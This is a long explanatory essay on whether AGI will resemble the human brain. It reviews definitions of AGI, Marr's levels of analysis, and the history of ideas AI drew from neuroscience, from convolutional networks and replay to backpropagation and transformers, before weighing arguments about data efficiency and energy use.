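# Will AGI be built on the principles of the human brain, and does resemblance to human cognition show how near it is?

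## What does it mean for AGI to be built on the brain's principles?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, unlike a narrow system that only plays chess. The human brain is the only example of general intelligence that everybody accepts, and researchers disagree about how closely an AGI would have to resemble it. Some think engineers will have to copy the way the brain or the mind works, while others expect to reach the same abilities by quite different means. Neuroscientists and psychologists can compare AI systems with brain recordings and with people's test results, but there is disagreement about whether growing similarity is a sign that AGI is close. The answer depends a good deal on how one defines "AGI" and "brain-like", and neither term has a settled definition.

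### Definitions of AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" originally included a comparison with the brain. In a 1997 paper on military technology, Mark Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that can reason with general knowledge wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg coined the same phrase independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) says that Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Their definition refers to people's abilities instead of the brain's complexity and speed.

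Later definitions mostly still compare AI with people, but differ over which people and which tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, prefer to define several levels of AGI. Their "Competent AGI" level, which they think best fits most earlier uses of the term, requires a system to perform at or above the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. For English writing, skilled adults are only those who are literate and fluent in English. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" as its standard, and scores systems against it with adapted human intelligence tests.

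In 2007 Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that does not mention humans: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Benjamin Todd quotes it in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) and notes that generality and capability both come in degrees, so any threshold for AGI is arbitrary, though the human level is a natural place to draw the line. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that humans are not general intelligences, and concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different targets.

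The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks, rather than how well it performs. He began the ARC-AGI series of tests, which apply this definition using novel puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In the original format, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

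Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that such definitions measure different quantities, and tests several of them on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance. It failed under definitions based on psychometric profile and skill acquisition, and could not be judged under the economic definition without data on whether AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts are open to dispute, but it seems hard to deny that two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about how far it is from AGI.

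None of the human-based definitions since Gubrud's refers to what goes on inside the system. Morris and colleagues hold as a principle that a definition should cover capabilities and not processes, so an AGI need not think or understand in a human-like way. Whether it would have to resemble a brain internally is then an empirical question that the definition leaves open.

### The systems under comparison

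An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer errors on its examples. The units are a loose simplification of nerve cells. A transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, is a neural network for sequences such as text. For each item in the sequence, it computes how much to draw on each of the other items, an operation that engineers call attention. A large language model is a very large neural network, usually a transformer, that developers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Developers often wrap the model in a harness, software that gives it memory and tools and lets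 it act in a loop.

Other terms come from the study of the mind. A cognitive architecture is the set of components that make up a mind, such as working memory, long-term memory and a mechanism for choosing the next action, and the ways they interact. It stays the same while the knowledge inside it changes. A neurosymbolic system combines a trained neural network with explicit symbols, rules, programs or proofs. A simple example is a language model that writes mathematical proofs, paired with a program that checks every step.

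### Marr's three levels

Many researchers describe what a brain and a machine have in common using terms from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *Vision* (1982), Marr argued that fully understanding any information-processing device requires explaining it at three levels: what problem it solves and why it solves that one, what algorithm and representation it uses, and what physical mechanism carries out the algorithm. For example, Marr and Ellen Hildreth worked through the problem of finding edges in an image at all three levels.

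The problem of detecting edges can be described without mentioning neurons or computers. An image is a grid of brightness values, and the task is to find the places where brightness changes because something in the world changes: a shadow falls, a surface turns away from the viewer, or one material gives way to another. In *Theory of Edge Detection*, Marr and Hildreth (1980) point to two facts that any solution can rely on. These changes occur over a wide range of scales, and each is confined to one place at its own scale, because the visible world consists of contours, creases and scratches, and hardly ever of ripples that spread across the whole view.

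Their algorithm first blurs the image so that only changes above a certain size remain. It then takes the second derivative of brightness (the rate at which its slope changes) and marks the points where that derivative passes through zero. This works because brightness rises most steeply in the middle of an edge. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50. The steps between neighbours are 0, 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, 0, and the differences between those steps are 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0. The sign changes between the pixels with values 20 and 40, so the algorithm marks the edge there.

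Marr and Hildreth blur a two-dimensional image, I, with a Gaussian, G, an average of nearby points weighted by a bell curve, and differentiate with the Laplacian, ∇², which treats all directions alike. The two operations combine into one filter, so the edges lie at the zero-crossings of ∇²G ∗ I, where ∗ means sliding the filter across the image. They chose the Gaussian because no other curve balances staying compact in space and letting through only a narrow range of scales as well. The procedure runs at several sizes of blur and records a physical edge where zero-crossings from neighbouring sizes coincide.

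Marr and Hildreth proposed particular cells as the physical mechanism. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex, "on-centre" cells respond to a bright spot with a dark surround and "off-centre" cells respond to the reverse. Their responses look much like the output of the filter ∇²G. In the proposal, on-centre cells carry the positive part of the filtered image and off-centre cells carry the negative part. If an on-centre cell and a neighbouring off-centre cell are both active, a zero-crossing must run between them. A cell in the visual cortex that fires only when both are active would therefore detect an edge, and a cell that takes its input from a row of such pairs would detect an edge at one orientation. Marr and Hildreth offered this as an incomplete model, since it ignores the fact that many cortical cells prefer one direction of movement. They also ran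 the algorithm without any cells, as a computer program on images of 320 by 320 pixels.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. The same algorithm can run on very different hardware. A child who adds two numbers from right to left may be following the same algorithm as a cash register, and Marr mentions a machine made of wooden Tinkertoy parts that plays noughts and crosses by a standard method that cannot lose. A single problem can also be solved by many algorithms. Marr and Tomaso Poggio wrote two for matching the views from the left and right eyes, and experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use the first and probably uses something close to the second. Hardware does influence the choice of algorithm. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer of Marr's day had about as many connections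 as logic gates, which favoured doing things one after another. But Marr thought research should begin with the problem, and he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying the flight of birds through feathers alone.

### Senses of "brain-like"

The label "brain-like" means little unless one specifies the level of resemblance. The most literal sense is a physical copy. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) places the simulation of a whole brain in biophysical detail at this level. Networks whose units exchange brief spikes, as neurons do, are a much more modest attempt at physical likeness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which concerns the assessment of consciousness in AI, splits Marr's physical level into the causal structure of the device, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's coupling with its environment. This distinction is useful for AGI too, because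 a researcher who thinks AGI needs spiking hardware and one who thinks it needs a body both want physical resemblance, but a spiking chip in a rack would not meet the second researcher's requirement.

At the level of the algorithm, developers can borrow from the brain without copying its biology. They might borrow a learning rule (how connections change with experience), the layout of the brain's regions (which parts exist and what they send to one another) or the form in which the brain represents information. Steven Byrnes, in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, revised in 2024, uses "brain-like AGI" in this sense, to mean AI with algorithmic ingredients similar to those that give people general intelligence, so that it can do the same intelligent things "for the same underlying reasons". This definition doesn't require spiking neurons, and Byrnes expects developers to leave out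 whatever parts they can. The cerebellum may be one such part, since some people born without one hold down jobs and live independently.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for calling a model brain-like, which covers its representations as well as its behaviour. The model must behave as people or animals do, and its internal activity must differ from a brain's by no more than one brain's activity differs from another's. The experimenter chooses how to measure the difference, so a model may pass on one measure and fail on another. Researchers in this area often call such similarity "alignment", but AI safety researchers use the same word for an unrelated idea, the fit between a system's goals and human intentions.

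In the loosest sense, an AI system is brain-like if it shares human abilities. Burnell and colleagues use this sense when they propose comparing AI systems with people across ten cognitive faculties, citing Marr to justify looking at what a system accomplishes and ignoring how. Under the definitions of AGI given by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Hendrycks and colleagues, any AGI is brain-like in this sense, so the claim that AGI must be brain-like is true but uninformative. It also matters whether brain-like means matching human ability or behaving indistinguishably from people. Feather and colleagues observe that researchers do not generally count superhuman models as brain-like, because their performance distinguishes them from people, though a superhuman system can still be an AGI.

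### Necessity, route and indicator

The necessity claim is that no system can be an AGI without being brain-like at some stated level. The weaker route claim is that whoever builds the first AGI will do so by copying the brain, whether or not they had to. The indicator claim is that growing resemblance to the brain or to human cognition is evidence that AGI is near. In Bayesian terms, this requires the resemblance to be more probable if AGI is near than if it is far.

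Authors do not always make clear which of these claims they hold. *Brain-inspired AI Agent* (2024) presents agent designs that follow the brain's structure as a "promising pathway" to AGI, which supports the route claim but does not address necessity. Byrnes puts the chance of brain-like AGI well above one half, but this is not quite the route claim, because it counts tricks that engineers reinvent on their own as well as tricks they copy. Feather and colleagues call meeting the threshold that the brain sets "a necessary step before we can surpass it". This is a truism if the threshold is one of ability, but a strong necessity claim if it is one of internal activity. The second reading fits poorly with their remark that the brain need not be an optimal blueprint.

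The history of flight shows that a claim about the route to a technology can be largely true even when the claim that this route is necessary is false. Byrnes recalls that the Wright brothers drew extensively on large soaring birds but left out the flapping and used propellers, which airships already had. Copying birds helped produce the aeroplane, but flying machines in general did not require it, since balloons had carried people since 1783.

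Conversely, AGI might have to resemble the brain even if nobody copied it. Suppose every AGI needs a fast store for single episodes alongside slower learning from masses of data, a division of labour that many neuroscientists see in the brain. Engineers who knew no neuroscience might add such a store because their agents kept forgetting the previous day's work.

Resemblance can also be a useful sign of progress towards AGI without being necessary for it. In a primary school, shoe size is a fair guide to reading level because both increase with age, although children don't need large feet to read. Similarly, networks that learn from human writing might become more human-like inside as they become more capable, without anyone copying the brain. Their similarity to people could then track progress towards AGI, even if a system trained very differently could reach AGI without that similarity.

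A necessary feature, on the other hand, may appear too early to be a useful sign. Feather and colleagues report that on a standard set of recordings from the macaque's visual cortex, models predict neural activity about 90 percent as well as one animal's brain activity predicts another's, and a fairly small image-recognition network is among those that perform well. Every AGI may need visual representations of that kind, but a program that sorts photographs already has them and is nowhere near AGI. The route claim doesn't guarantee a useful sign either, because even if the first AGI copies the brain in some respect, it may come after decades of equally faithful copies that could do very little.

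## How much of today's AI came from neuroscience?

People who expect AGI to come from copying the brain can point to many ideas that AI took from neuroscience, but most of the borrowing was looser than the phrase "brain-inspired" suggests. In *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, Bavaresco (2026) points out that the phrase mixes fact with metaphor. The brain is partly modular, so copying a computation from the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, is very different from copying one from V1, which handles simple visual features.

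### The artificial neuron

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that each nerve cell is a logic device that is either on or off. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), they were trying to describe the nervous system and laid the foundation for AI by accident. A unit in their model switches on when the number of its inputs that are on reaches a threshold. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, and "or" if its threshold is one. Adding an input that blocks the unit gives "not", and networks of these units can evaluate any statement built from the three operations.

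Computer designers quickly took up the idea. John von Neumann's 1945 design for the EDVAC computer included a chapter on whether the machine was brain-like enough, and according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the only work he cited was McCulloch and Pitts's. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a unit with adjustable weights on its inputs and a rule for changing them after each mistake. In *Crossing the Cleft*, Chance, Aimone and colleagues (2020) call the perceptron essentially a simple model of a biological neuron and use it as their example of how heavily neuroscience has influenced AI.

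In Marr's terms, McCulloch and Pitts began at the level of physical mechanism, with a claim about what cells do, but they left out nearly all of the biology. Language models retain an idea at the level of the algorithm, which is to use a very large number of simple units with adjustable connections. Most of these units now output a graded number instead of switching on and off. *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, an opinion piece from the GPT-3 era in The Algorithmic Bridge, complains that deep learning courses still teach more or less the 1943 model of the neuron, and estimates that a real neuron has perhaps a hundred times the computing power of an artificial one.

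### Vision and convolutional networks

AI's clearest borrowing from neuroscience is in computer vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Each "simple cell" responded to light in one part of the visual field. Typically, light in one region of that part excited the cell and light in the regions beside it suppressed the cell, so it responded most strongly to a bar or edge at the right angle. They later described "complex cells", which respond to an edge at a given angle over a range of positions, and suggested that each one pools the outputs of many simple cells.

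Kunihiko Fukushima turned this into a program, the neocognitron, in 1980. One layer of units checks every position in the image for a small feature. The next layer responds if the feature appears anywhere in a small neighbourhood, so the network tolerates slight shifts. Further pairs of layers find larger and more complicated features. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this type, now known as a convolutional network, to read handwritten digits. Such networks dominated computer vision in the 2010s. Fukushima borrowed at the level of algorithm and representation, since he copied the order of processing steps and the kinds of feature, but not the cells.

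He also made an important change by having all the units that look for a given feature in a convolutional network use the same weights, shifted to different positions. Hubel and Wiesel's cells differed in more than position. Some had long narrow centres and others had large ones, their receptive fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of visual angle, and 36 of the cells responded to only one eye while nine responded to either.

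Weight sharing, a departure from biology, contributed a lot to the success of convolutional networks. Suppose a layer scans a 28 by 28 pixel image with a 5 by 5 filter, which fits in 576 positions. If every position had its own weights, the network would have to learn 14,400 of them to detect one feature. Sharing the weights reduces that to 25, and whatever the network learns about edges in one corner applies everywhere else in the image.

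### Experience replay and the hippocampus

DeepMind's founders saw building intelligence and understanding the brain as one project. In 2015 the company published a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score. The program stored up to a million of its recent experiences and trained on small random batches of them. Without such a store, a network learns from long runs of nearly identical frames and tends to lose what it learned earlier. DeepMind's researchers called this method "experience replay", described it as biologically inspired, and compared it to the way the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences during rest and sleep.

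Long-Ji Lin described experience replay in 1992 as a way to get more learning out of each experience, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported their well-known recordings from sleeping rats, in which hippocampal cells that had fired together while the animal explored fired together again. In 1995 James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used the forgetting they saw in artificial networks to explain why a brain would need a fast memory in the hippocampus alongside slow learning in the cortex. So ideas were moving in both directions between AI and neuroscience. The likeness between the brain's replay and DeepMind's is again at the level of the algorithm, and it is only partial. The hippocampus often replays events in sequence and speeded up, whereas DeepMind's program drew them at random to break up the sequence.

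### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

With temporal-difference learning, the engineering came first and later explained the biology. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto were interested in how animals learn, and in 1981 they published a model of classical conditioning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food. Sutton set out the general method in 1988, and in 1990 he and Barto applied it to conditioning. Between 1981 and 1990, they had worked out what problem a learner faces when rewards come late. Their two treatments of conditioning drew on largely the same experiments, so if the animal data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, they would probably have found it in 1981.

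The method keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward will follow from each situation, and corrects it using the difference between successive estimates:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, γ is a discount on later rewards, and δ is the prediction error. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and is always followed by juice worth 1, with γ set to 1. At first the light has a value of 0, so δ is 0 when the light comes on and 1 when the juice arrives. After many trials the light has a value of 1, so δ is 1 when the light comes on and 0 when the juice arrives (1 + 0 − 1). If the experimenter then withholds the juice, δ is −1 when it was due.

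Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern in monkeys' dopamine cells. The cells fired when the monkeys got unexpected juice. With training, they fired at the signal instead, and they fired less than usual when expected juice didn't come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that the cells broadcast a temporal-difference error. Some neuroscientists now prefer other explanations, but this one has guided research on dopamine ever since.

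Ideas have moved from engineering into neuroscience more than once. In *The promise of NeuroAI*, Murray gives the history of the Kalman filter, a method for combining noisy measurements with a running prediction. An electrical engineer discovered it, aerospace engineers refined it, and neuroscientists eventually adopted it. Neuroscience also took its theories of efficient coding from Claude Shannon's work on communication.

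### Backpropagation

None of these ideas explains how a network with many layers learns. When the network makes an error, the training program has to determine how much each weight contributed, for possibly billions of weights. The standard method is backpropagation. The program runs an input forward through the network, storing each unit's output, and compares the result with the target. It then works backwards, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

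A chain with two weights shows the steps. The input is 2, the first weight is 0.5 and the second weight is 3, so the middle unit has the value 1 and the output is 3. If the target is 2 and the error is half the squared difference between output and target, the error changes at a rate of 3 − 2 = 1 as the output changes. The rate for the second weight is 1 times the middle value, or 1. The rate for the first weight is 1 times the second weight times the input, or 1 × 3 × 2 = 6. Subtracting a hundredth of each rate from its weight gives weights of 0.44 and 2.99 and an output of about 2.63, which is closer to the target.

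In backpropagation, the correction to one weight depends on the values of weights further down the line. A computer can read any number in its memory, but a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, has no known access to the strength of later synapses. Nerve fibres also normally carry signals one way. To run backpropagation as written, a brain would need a second set of connections going backwards, with strengths that kept matching the forward ones as learning changed both. It would also have to keep the activity from the forward pass while precise positive and negative errors travelled back. Stephen Grossberg and Francis Crick both raised objections of this sort in the 1980s.

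Engineers did not learn backpropagation from neuroscientists. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who made the method famous in 1986, wrote that in its current form it was not a plausible model of learning in the brain. Much of the mathematics was older, and Seppo Linnainmaa had published the general technique in 1970 while studying rounding errors in computer programs. The brain may still do something similar, and neuroscientists have spent decades looking for a version it could run. In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if the backward connections are random and fixed, because the forward weights gradually adjust to fit them.

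### The transformer

The transformer grew out of machine translation. Around 2014, translation networks read a sentence word by word and compressed it into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, which worked badly for long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network look back at all the source words and decide how much weight to give each one as it wrote the translation. In 2017 the Google team kept this operation but dropped the word-by-word reading, because chips could then process all the words of a training sentence at once and information could pass between distant words in a single step. The transformer still uses artificial neurons and represents words as patterns over many units, an idea with roots in psychology and neuroscience, but its distinctive part came from engineers working on translation.

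An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each word, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the current word's query with the keys of the other words and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For a query q, keys K and values V, the output is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key and softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If three words have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output is the weighted average of their values.

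In psychology, "attention" is how people select some of what reaches their senses, because they can't process all of it. They largely lose the rest. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the viewers who were counting basketball passes failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. A standard transformer has no such bottleneck. It compares each word with every word it has access to, many times in parallel. This takes a lot of processing, since doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Transformer attention is more like looking something up in memory by a partial match.

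Murray disagrees about the origin of the attention mechanism, crediting neuroscientists with discovering it and computer scientists with rediscovering and popularising it. Even if neuroscientists did find it first, computer scientists who rediscovered it didn't borrow it from them. Similarly, James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens showed in 2021 that a transformer with a suitable way of encoding position closely resembles existing models of the hippocampus, but nobody had designed the transformer from those models.

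### Counting the influence

Individual stories are easy to cherry-pick, but Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, took a more systematic approach and analysed citations between AI and neuroscience. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Duarte concludes that the connection is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscience mostly gets tools from AI, while much of what AI gets from neuroscience is classical concepts. The tools would include programs like DeepLabCut, which tracks animals' movements automatically. Duarte thinks AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery", which fits the history of backpropagation and the transformer.

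In a commentary published on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page, Kim Stachenfeld replies that the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers is a substantial footprint, and that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. The number of papers can rise even if the connection between the fields is limited. If neuro-inspired papers went from 100 in a field of 1,000 to 500 in a field of 50,000, to take invented figures, their number would grow fivefold while their share fell from 10 percent to 1 percent. The parallels are harder to interpret, because engineers may have arrived at the same designs on their own, as Lin seems to have done with replay.

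The other commentary argues that citation graphs may underestimate the influence of neuroscience, and proposes tracing it through the people who carried ideas between the fields. This seems right but incomplete. Hinton trained as a psychologist, and citations don't record habits of thought. But citation counts can also overstate the influence. DeepMind's Atari team cited hippocampal papers, which a count would treat as evidence of neuroscience's influence, although the technique was already in the engineering literature.

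The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding a post at Stanford. It describes AI and neuroscience as fields that share historical roots but later diverged, and suggests that AI is likely to help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still be able to help AI in the long term. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the fields diverged because once researchers had found a way to make simple artificial neurons learn, making the neurons more realistic risked breaking the learning.

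### What the history implies for the route claim

Whether the claim that AGI will be built on the brain's principles fits this history depends on how much copying it requires. If a simplified neuron is enough, any AGI made from neural networks will count as a copy of the brain, and the claim doesn't help engineers decide what to do next. If the learning rule or the overall design must come from neuroscience, today's language models don't qualify, and an AGI developed directly from them would count against the claim.

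It is also hard to know how AI would have developed without borrowing from neuroscience. Convolutional networks came from Hubel and Wiesel's work, but engineers also had a good reason to use one filter everywhere in an image, because an edge looks much the same wherever it falls. Marr and Hildreth applied a single filter across the whole image in the same year that Fukushima published the neocognitron. Perhaps neuroscience only brought convolutional networks forward by some years. Histories of AI also can't show how often such borrowing succeeds, because they repeat the few borrowings that worked and rarely include the brain-inspired designs that failed.

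AI's past borrowing from neuroscience, however extensive, would not show that it needs to borrow more. The Algorithmic Bridge accepts that people can reasonably believe AI has already taken enough from biology, although it supports the 2022 NeuroAI white paper, which called for more research joining the two fields. It argues instead that AI left neuroscience too early. Aircraft designers could abandon flapping wings because they had a theory of aerodynamics that covered both birds and planes, and there is no equivalent theory of intelligence. The lack of one is a reason to expect trouble, but AI has made most of its progress since leaving neuroscience, without such a theory. The recent divergence doesn't settle the question either, because an ability that current systems lack might still be easiest to copy from the brain.

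I think Sutton and Barto are the most awkward case for the route claim, because they wanted to learn from animals and had the data available.

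## What are the reasons to think AGI must resemble the brain?

AI engineers have sometimes learned from the brain, but that history doesn't show that they have to. Researchers who think AGI will need more of the brain's design rely on other arguments, and they disagree about which parts of the brain matter.

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the brain-research company Numenta, holds the strongest view. He said in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "we will not be able to create fully intelligent machines" until people understand how the human brain works. He doesn't expect intelligent machines to contain living cells, but he thinks researchers can sort the brain's necessary principles from its incidental ones only after they understand both. He would start with the neocortex, the outer sheet that makes up 70 to 75 percent of the human brain's volume and looks much the same everywhere.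 Hawkins follows the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who argued in 1978 that one complex circuit, repeated across the sheet, handles vision, language and mathematics. An area becomes visual because it is connected to the eyes, and in people born blind the same area takes on other work. If this is right, anyone who understood the circuit would understand most of human intelligence.

Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) make a weaker claim in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*. Their white paper, whose 27 authors include Hawkins, proposes that research combining neuroscience and AI, or NeuroAI, would "accelerate" progress. They think it "quite likely" that AI needs new inspiration from natural intelligence, which is a hedged form of the route claim. They would begin with animals, using an "embodied Turing test" that compares an artificial beaver with a real one at building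 dams, or an artificial squirrel with a real one at jumping through trees. They reason that abstract thought is a recent addition to much older skills of sensing and moving, so an AI that matched a mouse at those skills would have much less left to achieve. AI has since developed in roughly the opposite order. In a successor paper, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) grant that language models solve open problems in mathematics, but complain that no system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen.

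Steven Byrnes would copy the brain's learning algorithm but not its neurons. One of his examples is a small cluster of nerve cells that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. The mechanism is so intricate that biologists still struggle to explain it, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of code. Byrnes thinks the same is true of most useful things the cortex does, so building brain-like AGI should be far easier than understanding the brain. He does not think AGI must resemble the brain, because he regards language models as another possible route to it.

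### The only working example

The brain is the only thing known to have general intelligence, and copying a working example is safer than inventing something new, so it seems that people who want AGI should copy the brain. Demis Hassabis, the neuroscientist who runs Google DeepMind, accepts the first premise, calling the brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). But he uses the brain to judge when AGI has arrived, which for him means matching everything the brain can do. He has "no doubt" that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include today's language models, will form the backbone of any AGI, perhaps with a few more breakthroughs as big as the transformer.

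Hassabis used to emphasize neuroscience more. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he gave talks in DeepMind's early days with titles like "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". In a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026), he said that probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers handled language after learning it from the internet, without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. He suspects that the models get some contact with the world indirectly, through the people who rate their answers.

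The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible but not that there is only one way to get it, because nobody can tell from a single example which features are essential. Other species offer a little more evidence. Wack (2026) proposes that rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans have four distinct levels of intelligence, each with its own architecture for passing feedback around the brain, so a bigger rodent brain would not be equivalent to a human one. If so, a larger language model might not be enough either, which would be a reason to change its architecture but not necessarily to make it more like ours. Crows make tools without a layered neocortex, which suggests that evolution found more than one arrangement for some kinds of intelligence.

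The claim that AGI must resemble the brain can be defended by making it more abstract. In the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond* (January 2026), the neuroscientist Blake Richards writes that any intelligent system, whether a brain or a large language model, must follow certain general principles. This may well be true, but if language models already follow these principles, it is no reason to copy more of the brain. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) suggests that neuroscientists should look for generative AI's principles in the brain. If they found them there, engineers would have arrived at brain-like principles without copying the brain.

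The fact that the brain is our only example of general intelligence therefore supports, at most, the claim that copying it is one route to AGI. A builder can be confident that a good enough copy would work, but can't infer from this how long it would take to make one.

### Learning from less data

Children learn to talk from far less language than AI models get. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that they hear 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. By the age of 13, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) puts the total at about 100 million words, with a range of 50 to 200 million, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) puts it at 100 million to 1 billion. Many current models train on 1 to 10 trillion words, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language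 Models* (2026). Depending on the estimates, such a model gets 1,000 to 200,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard.

Advocates of brain-like AI infer that AGI will need to learn the way the brain does, because people become generally intelligent with far less data than current training methods need. The inference also requires that no other method could learn from so little data, which nobody has shown. *Baby Scale* (2026) attributes the gap to several likely causes, including the models' architecture, how developers train them and the data itself.

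Frank's study suggests that children get better at learning words as they grow. Using parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese, he modeled the odds that a child says a given word as proportional to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, each hour of listening counts as much as the last. Across the five sets of data, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, the odds nearly triple when a child gets 10 percent older, whereas at 1 they would rise by only 10 percent. Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Their κ stayed around 1, so they did not get better at learning as they went along.

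Children's learning may accelerate partly because their brains are growing, since memory and processing speed improve a great deal in the first three years. Frank also suggests that children learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. This ability needn't depend on anything peculiar to the brain. Large models can often use an invented word correctly after reading a single definition, although Frank notes that such abilities typically emerge only after vastly more data than a child receives. His results come from statistical fits to parents' reports and cover only conventional training of small models, so they don't show that learning in artificial networks in general cannot accelerate.

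The comparison of word counts is also somewhat unfair to the models. Children see, touch and talk back, so *Reading Without a Reader* treats its own comparison as illustrative. Sight can't explain the whole gap, because children born blind learn to talk too. But a model trained on trillions of words also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no 13-year-old knows. Ordinary engineering may close some of the remaining gap. *Once Upon a Time* reports that the most promising improvements in the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, have come from changes in architecture and training objective.

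How much it matters that AI systems need far more data than people do depends on the definition of AGI. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so by his definition a system that needs thousands of times more experience than a person is not yet AGI. Under definitions based on performance, the amount of training data is irrelevant as long as developers can supply it. Even Chollet's definition requires only that a system learn efficiently, by whatever method, so the data gap is a reason to study how children learn but doesn't prove that AGI must learn the same way.

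### Twenty watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and AI uses a great deal more. Advocates of brain-like AI conclude that energy will limit AI until engineers adopt the brain's way of computing. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) starts from data centres' growing demand for electricity and water. *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Hassabis has said AI lags far behind the brain in efficiency.

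The difference has physical causes. Conventional computers keep memory and processing apart, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic. In the brain, synapses both store information and help process it. Neurons are also silent most of the time. In their 2022 white paper, Zador and colleagues explain that a spike uses several orders of magnitude more energy than silence, and that even very active neurons rarely fire in more than one millisecond out of ten. Neuromorphic chips imitate this by working only when a spike arrives. In 2022, Zador and colleagues judged such chips more efficient than ordinary ones but "far less useful", partly because they were hard to train.

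Advocates' figures for the energy gap between the brain and AI vary enormously. A brain uses about 175 kilowatt-hours a year. Zador and colleagues' 2022 figure for training GPT-3, over 1,000 megawatt-hours, would run one brain for about 5,700 years. Their 2026 figure for a frontier model, about 50 gigawatt-hours, would run one for about 285,000 years. 汪 writes in a Chinese popular-science article that training a top model takes only as much energy as a brain uses in hundreds of years, which is too low even for GPT-3. In *Neuromorphic computing*, Dickman (2025) cites an estimate that the world's language models will use 25 trillion dollars of electricity a year by 2027, but adds that this is probably too high. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that sum would buy roughly eight times as much electricity as the world generates in a year.

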